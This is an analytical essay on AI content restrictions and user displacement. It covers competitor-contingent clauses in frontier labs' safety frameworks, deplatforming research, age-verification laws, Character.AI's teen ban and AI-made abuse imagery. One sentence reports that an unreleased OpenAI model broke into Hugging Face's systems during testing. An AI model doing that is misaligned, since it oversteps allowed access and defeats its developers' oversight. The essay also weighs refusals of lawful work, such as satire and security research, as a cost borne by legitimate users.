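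Exempting verified customers makes a strict filter cheaper. In the earlier example, a filter that drove away $10 million of business a year was worth having only if a scandal would cost the company more than $2 billion. Suppose $8 million of that business came from laboratories and security firms that could prove who they were. If the company exempts them and spends $1 million a year checking applicants, the filter costs it $3 million a year. The filter is then worth having for any company that would lose more than $600 million in a scandal, provided the exempted customers don't cause one themselves.

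That condition is serious, because a criminal could steal a researcher's account, or a researcher could turn out to be a criminal. Anthropic would also find it harder to escape blame, because it would have chosen that customer. Applications also suit established institutions better than students or amateurs. An amateur who looks for security flaws in her spare time may not qualify for Mythos, but she can run an open-weight model without asking anyone.

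Anthropic may have divided the model for reasons other than competition, since it would have grounds to keep dangerous help from the public even if it had no rivals. But a security firm that Fable keeps refusing would have a good reason to buy from OpenAI instead, and Mythos gives that firm a way to stay with Anthropic.

The method works less well for the embarrassing but lawful requests that people usually complain about. Nobody can certify that a person is a satirist. For erotica, the obvious dividing line is age, and A Crítica reported that OpenAI has been working on systems that estimate users' ages. OpenAI's plan for adults, another attempt to run one chatbot with two sets of rules, has been stalled since March.

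### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework covers models that could help cause severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It deals with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas, OpenAI promises not to release it without adequate safeguards.

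The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework added a way to lower those safeguards. OpenAI explained that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Under the framework, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it can relax its requirements only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to back this up.

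Under another, less discussed passage of the framework, OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough by considering factors that include the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. That passage doesn't require an announcement, so rivals' conduct could influence a decision without OpenAI invoking the more debated clause.

The clause still appears to be in force. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the 2025 framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company announced in August that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the 2025 framework in September, when Astra became the company's first model rated "Critical", the level above High. At the end of that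 month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework for new training practices. It doesn't seem to have published a replacement for the 2025 framework yet.

Anthropic had a similar clause before OpenAI did. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. But its main promise, to pause if its safeguards weren't ready in time, was still unconditional, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes.

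When Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, it divided its plans into two sets. It expects to carry out the first whatever its rivals do, including its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second is a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic promises to follow only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, lets the company do less if a rival is careless.

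Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that if other public models are similarly capable and "have few mitigations", the extra risk from releasing Google's own model "is likely low".

| Company | How rivals' conduct matters | What limits the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | It must confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
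| Anthropic, July 2026 | It follows its strictest recommendations only if it is confident that relevant rivals do too | It plans to keep its own basic protections in any case |
| Google, April 2026 | It counts poorly protected rival models as a reason why its own release adds little risk | The remaining risk must still be acceptable in Google's judgment |

### The case for the clauses, and the objection

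The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard prevents less harm once another company has released an equally capable model without one. Suppose the unprotected model adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a terrible attack. A second such model might add only a tenth of a point, because most attackers already have what they need. The second developer's filters would then prevent very little harm while still blocking legitimate researchers. OpenAI used much the same reasoning before it released gpt-oss.

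Anthropic argues more broadly that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. This is plausible, but it also suits a company that wants to keep selling its models. Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise because it expected pressure from rivals, and it acknowledges that the situation it describes hasn't arisen yet.

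The main objection is that such clauses let the least careful company set everyone's standard. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after it appeared. The clause requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the careless rival, but that rival's safeguards could be very weak. If they scored 30 on a hypothetical scale, OpenAI could lower its own from 80 to 31 and still meet the requirement.

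The condition about overall risk should prevent such a fall, but it has a weakness too. If ten developers each add a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, together they add a full point, and each could say that its contribution was too small to matter. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the condition holds. Its safety group makes a recommendation, its leaders decide and a committee of its board oversees them. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion but doesn't have to.

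Open-weight models make the problem worse, because nobody can recall a model after its release. If a company released a dangerous open model without safeguards, other developers could keep citing it for years. Their clauses would still apply even if that company regretted the release and made its next model much safer.

A policy that doesn't mention rivals would not necessarily be better, because a company under pressure can rewrite a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did. OpenAI's clause at least requires it to disclose such a change publicly. Google's passage has no such requirement, so outsiders might never learn that a rival's weak safeguards had changed a decision. OpenAI's clause is therefore easier to hold a company to.

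OpenAI doesn't appear to have used its clause so far. In 2026 it became stricter on dangerous capabilities without waiting for competitors to do the same. After one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, OpenAI began to require monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing needed for its most capable training runs, Constantin reported.

OpenAI has since asked for rules that would also bind its competitors. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "collective action among frontier labs" and government measures to make safety keep pace with capabilities. By December it was proposing thresholds that no developer should cross without showing that its safeguards were adequate, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can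 fall behind its competitors. Shared thresholds would remove that disadvantage only if the least careful developers accepted them, and OpenAI hasn't yet said where the thresholds should be or how a company would show that its safeguards were adequate.

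## What happened when social media platforms tightened their rules

Social networks had to decide what to forbid long before chatbots became popular. Researchers have followed many of the users these networks removed to other sites, so there is evidence of how strict rules affected more than the company that adopted them.

### Why a network removes its own users

In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook would spend $3.7 billion on content moderation, more than Twitter's annual revenue. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021) explain in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* that a company might moderate even if it had no moral concerns and no fear of scandal, because removing some users can attract a larger number of others.

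In their economic model, each user has a position x between 0 (mild) and 1 (extreme), and users are spread evenly along that line. People enjoy posting, and extreme people enjoy it more, so posting is worth αx to them. Reading is worth v, but everyone dislikes posts more extreme than their own. The platform removes all users above a limit y. If everyone between x and y joins, a user at x gets

U(x) = αx + v − (y² − x²)/2

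The last term is the displeasure of reading those more extreme posts. People join if U is at least zero. A platform funded by advertising earns the same amount from each user, so it wants as many users as possible.

Suppose v is 0.32 and α is 0.2. If the platform removes nobody, the mildest 43% of the population stay away, leaving it with 57%. If it removes the most extreme fifth, everyone else joins and it has 80%. In general, the best limit for an advertising platform is √(2v), and moderation is profitable only if α is less than √(2v), meaning that people care more about reading than about posting.

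A platform that charges a subscription is less likely to moderate, but removes more content when it does. The table uses the same value of v.

| Value of posting (α) | Advertising platform | Subscription platform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Removes the most extreme 20% and keeps the rest | Removes the most extreme 54% and keeps the rest |
| 0.6 | Removes the most extreme 20% and keeps the rest | Removes nobody, and its price drives away the mildest 66% |

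Liu and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the written rules of 103 platforms. Only two didn't moderate at all, and both relied on subscriptions. The advertising platforms tended to have looser rules than the subscription ones, as the model predicts for platforms that moderate. But two platforms is a very small sample, and written rules are a poor guide to what a company removes.

In the model, a platform becomes large because it is strict, which reverses the usual explanation that large companies are strict because they have more to lose. A Knowledge at Wharton article on the research contrasts large platforms that depend on advertising with smaller ones that cater to particular ideologies and would rather leave speech alone.

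It has no competitors, but *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2023) adds a new one. Each user in this model has a position and a range of opinions they like to read, and joins a site only if a large enough share of its posts falls within that range.

In one example, an incumbent platform removes 5% of its users to keep another 10% who can't stand them. The removed users join a new platform that has no rules. A neighboring group follows them because it likes everything they write and dislikes some of what it reads on the old platform. Another large group then follows that one. These two groups make up 85% of all users, so the incumbent is left with only the 10% it wanted to keep, and it would have done better to let that 10% leave.

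But in another example, most people hold the same central position and will join only a site where nearly everyone agrees with them. The newcomer gets only the outcasts, so the incumbent can set almost any rules. A newcomer can also set stricter rules than the incumbent and attract people who dislike what they read on the incumbent's site. The outcome depends on what users want, which Dwork and colleagues don't estimate for any real network.

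### How many people moved

In the summer of 2015, Reddit, a website made up of volunteer-run forums, closed several forums for harassment. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) followed 22,211 people who had posted in r/fatpeoplehate, which ridiculed overweight people, and 3,347 who had posted in a violently racist forum. They matched each person with a Reddit user with a similar account age, popularity and number of posts.

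Most users of both forums kept posting on Reddit after the closures. Among r/fatpeoplehate users, 21% stopped, compared with 10% of their matches. For the racist forum, the figures were 19% and 16%. Chandrasekharan and colleagues also found 1,536 of the r/fatpeoplehate usernames, or 7%, on Voat, a rival site with looser rules. That count excludes anyone who chose a new name and may include unrelated people with the same username.

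Two other Reddit forums moved to websites of their own. r/The_Donald supported Donald Trump, and r/Incels was for men who believed that their looks doomed them to loneliness. Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020, and it banned r/Incels in November 2017. Organizers in both forums had already discussed leaving, and r/The_Donald's moderators had built a replacement. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) covers posts from the 120 days before and after each move.

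| Group | People posting, before and after | Posts and comments, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | 80,002, then 38,510 | 2.95 million, then 2.67 million |
| r/Incels | 18,088, then 2,270 | 358,000, then 411,000 |

The number of people fell by about half in one group and by seven-eighths in the other, but the total amount they wrote hardly fell in the first group and rose in the second. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report much larger falls in daily posts, of 55% and 73%. Those figures estimate the sudden drop at the time of the move, compared with the trend before it. The r/Incels forum had been growing, which makes its drop look larger, and activity among Trump's supporters rose sharply after police killed George Floyd in May 2020. The totals are approximate because some days of data are missing, but they are a better guide than the estimated drops to how much the groups still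 wrote.

Closing an entire site gave a different result. Parler was a lightly moderated social network with about 2.3 million daily users, many of them on the far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on January 11, 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and it stayed offline until February 25. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, used data from people paid to let the Nielsen Company track their browsing. These records cover many sites and show what people read as well as what they post.

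The researchers compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe networks, such as Gab, Rumble and Telegram. On phones, the shutdown lowered the chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day by 17.6 percentage points and raised the chance that they visited another fringe network by 15.9 points. On computers, the figures were 7.4 and 10.9 points. The total effect on their use of fringe networks was too small to distinguish from zero.

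The difference from Reddit makes sense because a Reddit user who lost one forum still had a working account and thousands of other forums, while a Parler user had lost the whole service and could choose among several similar sites. Events in American politics that month also gave people unusual reasons to look for such sites.

The best recent evidence again comes from Reddit. In June 2020 it banned about 2,000 forums at once for hateful content but left their users' accounts alone. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, examined nearly every public comment on Reddit that year, more than two billion, and identified about 189,000 people who had commented in the banned forums. The heaviest users of those forums stayed on Reddit and wrote about 10% more comments in other forums than they otherwise would have, and the increase lasted. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found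 no sign that people rebuilt the banned forums under other names on Reddit.

The increase came from users of left-wing forums, so other groups may respond differently. Reddit's records also can't show whether these users opened accounts on other sites. Still, a company can evidently block one kind of content without losing the people who wanted it.

### How those who moved behaved

People on the new sites posted much more than the average member had on Reddit. Users of the new site for Trump's supporters averaged 73 posts in 120 days, compared with 37 on Reddit, and the incel average rose from 20 to 181. Anger at the bans could explain the difference.

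Horta Ribeiro and colleagues checked this by finding people who used the same name on Reddit and the new site, 8,651 in the Trump group and 286 in the incel group. These people had been far more active than average on Reddit. After moving, a typical one posted roughly 43% less in the Trump group and 31% less in the incel group, and the most active quarter posted about a quarter as much as before. The averages rose because casual members didn't move.

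The researchers used a program that rates how rude or hostile a post is to score posts about the groups' usual targets, such as Democrats or women. In the Trump group, the share of these posts rated toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points after the move, a 42% increase. The share then declined slowly, at a pace that would have taken 150 days to reverse the increase, longer than the study lasted. Toxicity in the incel group showed no clear change.

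*Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, by Ali, Saeed and colleagues, studied individual users who had been suspended from Twitter or Reddit and had accounts on Gab, a network that advertises free speech. Most had joined Gab after they were last active on the old site (59% of the Twitter users whose timing the researchers could determine, and 76% of the Reddit users). They posted more often on Gab than they had on Twitter or Reddit. The former Reddit users became more toxic overall. Among the former Twitter users, about 60% became slightly less toxic and 20% became much more toxic.

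This study has no comparison group of people who joined Gab without being suspended, so Gab itself may have changed the suspended users. It also covers only people who joined Gab, so it can't show what share of suspended users move to another platform.

*The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) makes a better comparison, between verified users of Gettr, another network with a largely right-wing audience, who had been banned from Twitter and those who still had Twitter accounts. The two groups looked alike in other respects, but the banned users were more active on Gettr and stayed longer. People who could still use Twitter apparently had less need for Gettr.

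The evidence on people who stayed under stricter rules is more encouraging, but early studies exaggerated the improvement. Chandrasekharan and colleagues listed the hateful words typical of the two forums that Reddit closed in 2015. Former members who remained on Reddit used these words 81% to 91% less after the closures, relative to matched users. But Di Lizia and Shevchenko point out that the count from before the closures included posts in the closed forums, so the total would have fallen even if members had written exactly as before everywhere else on Reddit.

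Di Lizia and Shevchenko counted only comments outside the banned forums. Former members used about 20% fewer slurs there after the 2020 bans, mainly because of a fall among users of right-wing forums. The fall remained when the researchers compared people within the same discussion. This suggests a real change in how people wrote, but a much smaller one than the 2015 figures imply. Some of the difference between the 2015 and 2020 results could also come from the different forums and years. The paper is still a working draft.

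There was a similar result at Parler, a permissive site that tightened its own rules after it came back online. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) reports that existing users then wrote less toxic posts and shared fewer conspiracy and pseudoscience articles, but shared more links to questionable sources. Some users had moved to Gab, Rumble or Telegram, where the researchers couldn't see what they wrote.

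### How many people they still reached

The clearest effect of a ban is a smaller audience. The suspended Twitter users whom Ali and colleagues studied had an average of 7,764 followers on Twitter and 167 on Gab, a fall of 98%. Even if all their posts had become twice as hateful, far fewer people would have read them. After it left Reddit, the Trump group also gained about 78 fewer newcomers a day, a drop of 30%, and the incel group's intake fell by even more.

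Famous people also lose attention when platforms ban them. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) covers 165 bans of 101 influencers. A year after a ban, Google searches for the influencer were about 63% lower than they would otherwise have been, and views of their Wikipedia page were 43% lower. Because these measures don't depend on any one social network, they would include searches and page views by people who had followed the influencer to a new site.

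Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts after the Capitol attack. McCabe and colleagues, in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024), followed more than 500,000 active Twitter users before and after the removals. False stories circulated less afterward, including among remaining users who had followed the removed accounts. Within two weeks, the number of these 500,000 users sharing material from QAnon, a conspiracy movement, fell from about 650 to about 200.

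The researchers couldn't measure how much of the fall the bans caused, because the attack itself changed what people talked about and many people who had spread false stories left Twitter without being banned. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the same bans sharply reduced posts about vaccines from a community of right-wing American leaders. That looks like success if one examines that community alone, but part of the fall later reversed, and the paper concludes that Twitter was unable to moderate content effectively during the pandemic.

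*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* notes that researchers still disagree about the overall effects of deplatforming. Much of the disagreement disappears when each outcome is considered separately, because the same ban can cut someone's audience by 90%, make that person angrier and leave the total time people spend on extreme sites unchanged.

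### Two large networks loosen their rules

Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and later renamed it X. He dismissed many of its moderators and restored thousands of banned accounts. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey et al., 2025) measured hate speech on the platform from the start of 2022 until June 2023. The weekly rate was about 50% higher after the sale than in the months before it, and likes on hateful posts doubled. But the rise began just before the sale, and the researchers say they can't attribute it to any particular policy. X has since made its data much harder for researchers to get.

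Advertisers left X quickly. Musk said in July 2023 that its advertising revenue had fallen by about half. That November, Apple, Disney and IBM stopped advertising there after he endorsed an antisemitic post. In the model by Liu and colleagues, advertisers pay the same for every user whatever else is on the site, and X's experience shows that this assumption is unrealistic. But advertisers were reacting to Musk's own posts as well as to his rules, and he had also dismissed many of X's advertising sales staff. The fall in revenue therefore can't be used to estimate how much permissive rules cost a platform.

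It also didn't change Musk's mind. xAI bought X in March 2025 in a deal that valued it at $45 billion including debt, about what he had paid, but Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what an outsider would have offered. Some users left X for a stricter competitor, as Dwork and colleagues' model allows, but most stayed. Bluesky, a small network with tools for filtering out abuse, passed 20 million users in November 2024, shortly after the US presidential election in which Musk campaigned for Trump.

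Meta loosened its rules in January 2025. It ended its fact-checking program in the United States, allowed some insults about gender and sexuality that it had banned, and stopped automatically scanning for less serious violations. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but said it would also remove fewer innocent posts.

Meta's own figures for the first quarter of 2025 fit both predictions. The company reported about half as many moderation mistakes in the United States as in the quarter before. Bullying and harassment rose from 6 or 7 to 7 or 8 of every 10,000 views of Facebook content, and violent and graphic content rose from 6 or 7 to about 9. These increases are small, but Meta both counts the violations and defines them. A post that the new rules allow no longer counts as a violation, so the figures could stay level even if users saw more abuse.

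Advertisers didn't punish Meta as they had punished X. Meta's revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was 16% higher than a year earlier, and it has kept growing since. Meta changed its rules less than X did, and it sells advertising to millions of small businesses that have few good alternatives. A very large company can apparently loosen its rules without losing much revenue if its customers can't easily leave. Meta also seems to have been responding to politics, since it made the changes when Trump, who had long accused it of censorship, was about to return to office.

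### Age checks, where nobody needs an audience

Displacement is the movement of users from a restricted service to a less restricted one. A person who watches pornography doesn't need followers, so adult websites show what happens to displacement when audience size doesn't matter.

Since 2023, many American states have required adult sites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub, one of the largest, blocked all visitors in most of these states. Other sites ignored the laws, including XVideos, which is also very large. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang and colleagues (2025) used Google search data to compare each state that had a law with a combination of states that didn't, constructed so that searches in both had followed the same path before the law.

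Three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than in the twin, and searches for XVideos were 48% higher. Searches for VPNs, which get around the block by hiding a user's location, were 24% higher.

The percentages have different starting points, so they don't show that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to XVideos. Google's data also counts searches rather than visits and doesn't separate children from adults. Even so, the laws moved a good deal of demand to a company that ignored them. Switching took very little effort because the other site offered much the same thing and visitors had no friends or followers to leave behind. Users also didn't need a small startup, because another very large company was willing to serve them.

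### Which findings carry over to chatbots

The strongest finding in the research on bans, that users lose their audience when they move to another platform, applies least well to AI models. A banned Twitter user who moves to Gab loses nearly all of his readers. Somebody who wants a chatbot to write malicious software doesn't need an audience, and he can get the code privately from a less restricted model. Audience still matters when the user plans to publish the result. A propagandist whose account Facebook has closed gains little from a model that will write his posts, because he still has to find readers. The sexualized images that Grok made in public replies spread so fast partly because they had an immediate audience on X.

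People also stay on social networks because their contacts are there. In the model by Dwork and colleagues, people get all their enjoyment from other users' posts, so a new platform with few users can struggle even if its rules are better. A chatbot is just as useful when none of the user's friends use it. Stored preferences and habit give people some reason to stay, but less than a network of friends does. People whose requests a chatbot refuses should therefore find it easier to switch than banned social media users did, and the response to age-check laws is a better guide to what they will do than what happened on Reddit.

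A chatbot's refusal is more like Reddit's decision in 2020 to close forums without suspending their members than like a ban, because the user keeps the account and can still ask the same chatbot for other things. Most of those Reddit members stayed. The Gettr study similarly found that people who still had Twitter used the substitute less. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* reviews other research that found bans can lead people to use a mainstream and a fringe network side by side, as many people already do with AI assistants.

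Chatbot developers also largely lack the commercial reason for moderation. Social networks remove extreme users because others dislike reading their posts, but nobody reads a stranger's private conversation with a chatbot. The last term in Liu and colleagues' formula therefore drops out, leaving U(x) = αx + v, which is positive for everyone, so the company gains no users by turning anyone away. If developers were only trying to please their users, they should restrict lawful content less than social networks do. Yet Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama judged chatbots' hate-speech rules to be stricter, so developers must have had other reasons, plausibly including fear of embarrassment.

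A chatbot's refusal probably wouldn't radicalize anyone the way researchers fear a ban might. The Trump supporters who moved to their own site spent their time there with one another, after the casual members had left. Someone who switches chatbots doesn't join a group like that. A permissive chatbot could still encourage a person's worst ideas, but studies of forums can't show how often that happens.

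Ability matters far more for chatbots than for websites. Gab can display an insult as well as Twitter can, and XVideos can play a video as well as Pornhub can. A weaker AI model can write a crude joke about as well as the best one, so refusing the joke prevents very little. But the weaker model may fail completely at finding a flaw in a bank's software. For difficult tasks, a user who moves to a weaker model loses some ability to do harm, much as a banned influencer loses readers. The user's loss would shrink if permissive models caught up, whereas better software at Gab wouldn't bring back the influencer's followers.

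Despite these differences, the result from Parler applies best to chatbots. Shutting one permissive service did little while several similar ones stayed open, and this should hold at least as well for chatbots, because people can replace them more easily than a social network. The warning about measurement also applies. Reddit's bans looked very successful in its own data, partly because the data didn't include Voat. An AI company that counts only its own model's harmful answers would likewise overestimate the harm its refusals prevent.

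The studies also agree that the people who moved had been among the most active members before the bans. Most of the others stayed or gave up. It hardly matters if a small, determined minority goes elsewhere for offensive jokes, but a minority that goes elsewhere for help with a weapon could include the only people who would ever have used the answer. A low average rate of displacement is therefore much less reassuring for weapons.

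## Where refused users go and where harm occurs

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user may give up or get the same thing elsewhere. Whether strict rules reduce harm depends on how many users go elsewhere and how much damage they do there.

Let N be the number of harmful users a restriction stops, and h the average harm each of them did on the service before. A share m of them move to an alternative, where each does harm a. The restriction replaces N × h with m × N × a, so total harm falls if

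m < h / a

Suppose a company stops 800 users who each did one unit of harm. If 25% of them move to another service and each does twice as much harm there, those 200 users do 400 units of harm, half the original total. If each does four times as much harm, the total remains 800 units.

The ratio h / a can also be greater than 1. If the alternative works so poorly that people do only half as much harm with it, the ratio is 2. The restriction then lowers total harm even if every user moves to the alternative.

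The rule misleads if the people who move aren't typical. Suppose 100 of the 800 users did 5 units of harm each and the other 700 did 300 units between them. If only those 100 move and each then does twice as much harm, while the other 700 stop, total harm rises from 800 to 1,000 units even though only an eighth of the users moved. The rule still works if m is the share of the original harm done by the people who move, here 62.5%, instead of their share of the users. This matters because the social media users who followed their banned groups to new sites had been far more active than average.

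N doesn't include people who reword a refused request until the chatbot complies, because the refusal didn't stop them. The rule also leaves out the loss to people who meant no harm, such as a novelist who can't get help with a murder scene. That loss has to be weighed separately.

### Marginal risk

Researchers who study open-weight models make a similar comparison. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that critics should judge a model by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, such as a search engine or a photo editor. To assess this, an analyst has to name a specific threat, estimate how much of it exists without the model, and account for defenses that already work. They found that there was too little research at the time to measure the marginal risk of open models for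 most kinds of misuse.

The same idea applies to a closed chatbot, whose marginal harm per user is h − m × a, the harm prevented if the company stopped that user. In the first example, each user does one unit of harm on the service, but stopping them prevents only half a unit. Judging by its own records, the company would therefore overestimate the benefit by a factor of two.

### What people do with less restricted models

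The best usage data come from the OpenRouter marketplace. According to *State of AI*, open-weight models handled about a third of the text there by late 2025, and about 52% of that was role-play. Role-play with open models was therefore roughly a sixth of all text on OpenRouter. The share of role-play handled by closed models fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% in the autumn, while the share handled by open models from outside China rose from 22% to 43%.

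The researchers think looser content filters are part of the attraction of open models. This is plausible, but they had no record of refusals and never saw the conversations. A Google program sorted a sample of about one request in 400 by subject, and its role-play category combined adult material with ordinary adventure games. Most of this role-play probably harmed nobody. Open models are also much cheaper, which matters to someone who plays a long game every evening.

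Closed models' share of role-play can fall without any users leaving. If closed models handled 70 units of role-play in both May and the autumn, while open models went from 30 to 97, the closed share would fall from 70% to 42%. Following the same accounts over time would show whether users left, but the published figures are weekly totals.

OpenRouter's data also excludes models that people run on their own computers. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's company blog, points out that many people run small open models this way. Anyone who wants privacy for something illegal has a strong reason to do the same, so the users who matter most for the break-even rule are the most likely to be missing from the data.

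### After Character.AI turned teenagers away

In November 2025 Character.AI cut off a whole class of users on a date it had announced in advance, which should have been a good opportunity to study where displaced users go. The startup let people chat with millions of characters created by other users, and it was very popular with teenagers. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months in intimate conversations with its characters. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls finding, soon after the lawsuit, many characters devoted to suicide. One of them discouraged a reporter from calling a suicide hotline.

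Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025, that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It set a deadline of November 25. Until then, teenagers could chat for two hours a day (Jones, *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*). The site was getting about 184 million visits a month.

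Nobody appears to have tracked where individual teenagers went. Anecdotal evidence suggests that some never left. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the service, describes its age checks as weak and easy to get past with a false birth date. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported similar doubts the day after the announcement.

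Others evidently looked for substitutes. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit posts by Character.AI users, sorted some of the posts into a category that included moving to other platforms and the tools users built to help one another move. Such posts can show that people were leaving, but not how many left, how old they were or whether the age limit was the reason.

Comparing surveys from before and after the limit doesn't settle the question either. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) reported that 64% of the 1,458 American teenagers surveyed in September and October, just before the announcement, used chatbots. Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, found that 86% of 1,204 children used AI. That survey ran after the limit, from March 18 to 26, 2026, according to SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026). But it included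 children as young as nine and asked about AI in general, so the two figures aren't comparable.

The services children already used are a better clue to where they might have gone. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reported Pew's figures for particular services. *Internet of Children 2026* (Bigaj, Ciesiołkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) recorded what Polish children did on their devices instead of asking them. Scoop's *Australian Children Spent More Than Two Hours A Day On TikTok* reported data from Qustodio, which makes parental monitoring software.

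| Children | ChatGPT | Companion services |
|---|---|---|
| United States, aged 13 to 17, autumn 2025 (Engadget) | 59% | Character.AI 9% |
| Poland, aged 7 to 14, November 2025 (Bigaj and colleagues) | 43% | Under 4% for all companion apps |
| Australia, 2025 (Scoop) | 23% | PolyBuzz 1.9%, Character.AI 1.3%, Talkie 0.7% |

Many teenagers who lost Character.AI therefore probably had ChatGPT already. PolyBuzz, which advertises itself as "free, private, unrestricted AI chat", was also more popular than Character.AI among the Australian children in a year that mostly preceded the limit, so teenagers who wanted a less restricted companion could easily find one.

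A rise in ChatGPT use after November 2025 wouldn't prove displacement, because use was already rising. In Qustodio's *Lost in the scroll*, the share of monitored children who used the ChatGPT app rose from about one in 11 in 2024 to almost one in three in 2025. Records of individual devices would be much better evidence, but the Polish smartphone panel, which has such records, had only 259 children aged 7 to 14, so if 4% of them used companion apps, that would be about ten children.

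The result of the break-even rule depends on where users go and how much harm they suffer there. Suppose 1,000 teenagers each suffered one unit of harm on the old service. Then 300 stop, 400 move to a mainstream chatbot that does half as much harm, and 300 move to an unrestricted companion that does twice as much. Total harm falls from 1,000 units to 800. If the unrestricted companion instead does three times as much harm as the old service, the total rises to 1,100. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

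Losing an AI companion can be painful. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers, based on a program's unchecked age estimates. The writers described comfort and practice for real relationships, as well as dependence and neglected schoolwork. Many felt grief or distress over an AI companion even though they knew it was artificial. The rule doesn't count distress that the restriction causes.

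Adult users may soon have to leave Character.AI too. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company announced on October 12 that it had filed for bankruptcy to find a buyer and would shut the service down if it received no workable offer. The company, which investors had valued at over a billion dollars in 2023, blamed legal, regulatory and operational troubles. Its bankruptcy supports the argument that a startup with one product can have more to fear from a scandal than a large company does, although outsiders can't tell how much the lawsuits, the loss of teenage users and ordinary business problems each contributed.

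### Sexual images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse material and has it removed, counted 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It put 65% of the 2025 videos in the most serious category under British law. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but a change this large must also reflect better video models.

Committed offenders had good alternatives to mainstream services long before this. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and make unlimited images offline, with no chance of detection. A company that tightens the restrictions on its own image generator does little to stop these offenders.

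In January 2026, the IWF found sexualized pictures of girls aged about 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok. The pictures fell into the least serious category of criminal material, but one user had then used a different company's tool to turn them into material in the most serious category. If Grok had refused, that person would still have had the more dangerous tool.

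Most people who undress a classmate or a colleague in a picture use whatever tool is easy to find rather than dark-web forums. The publication Indicator studied 85 "nudify" websites in 2025 and estimated that together they had about 18.5 million visitors a month. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in pictures. These apps had been downloaded more than 700 million times, although many were general image editors that most customers presumably used for other things.

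Open models supply part of this trade. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 downloadable add-ons for making pictures of particular people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the add-ons depicted women.

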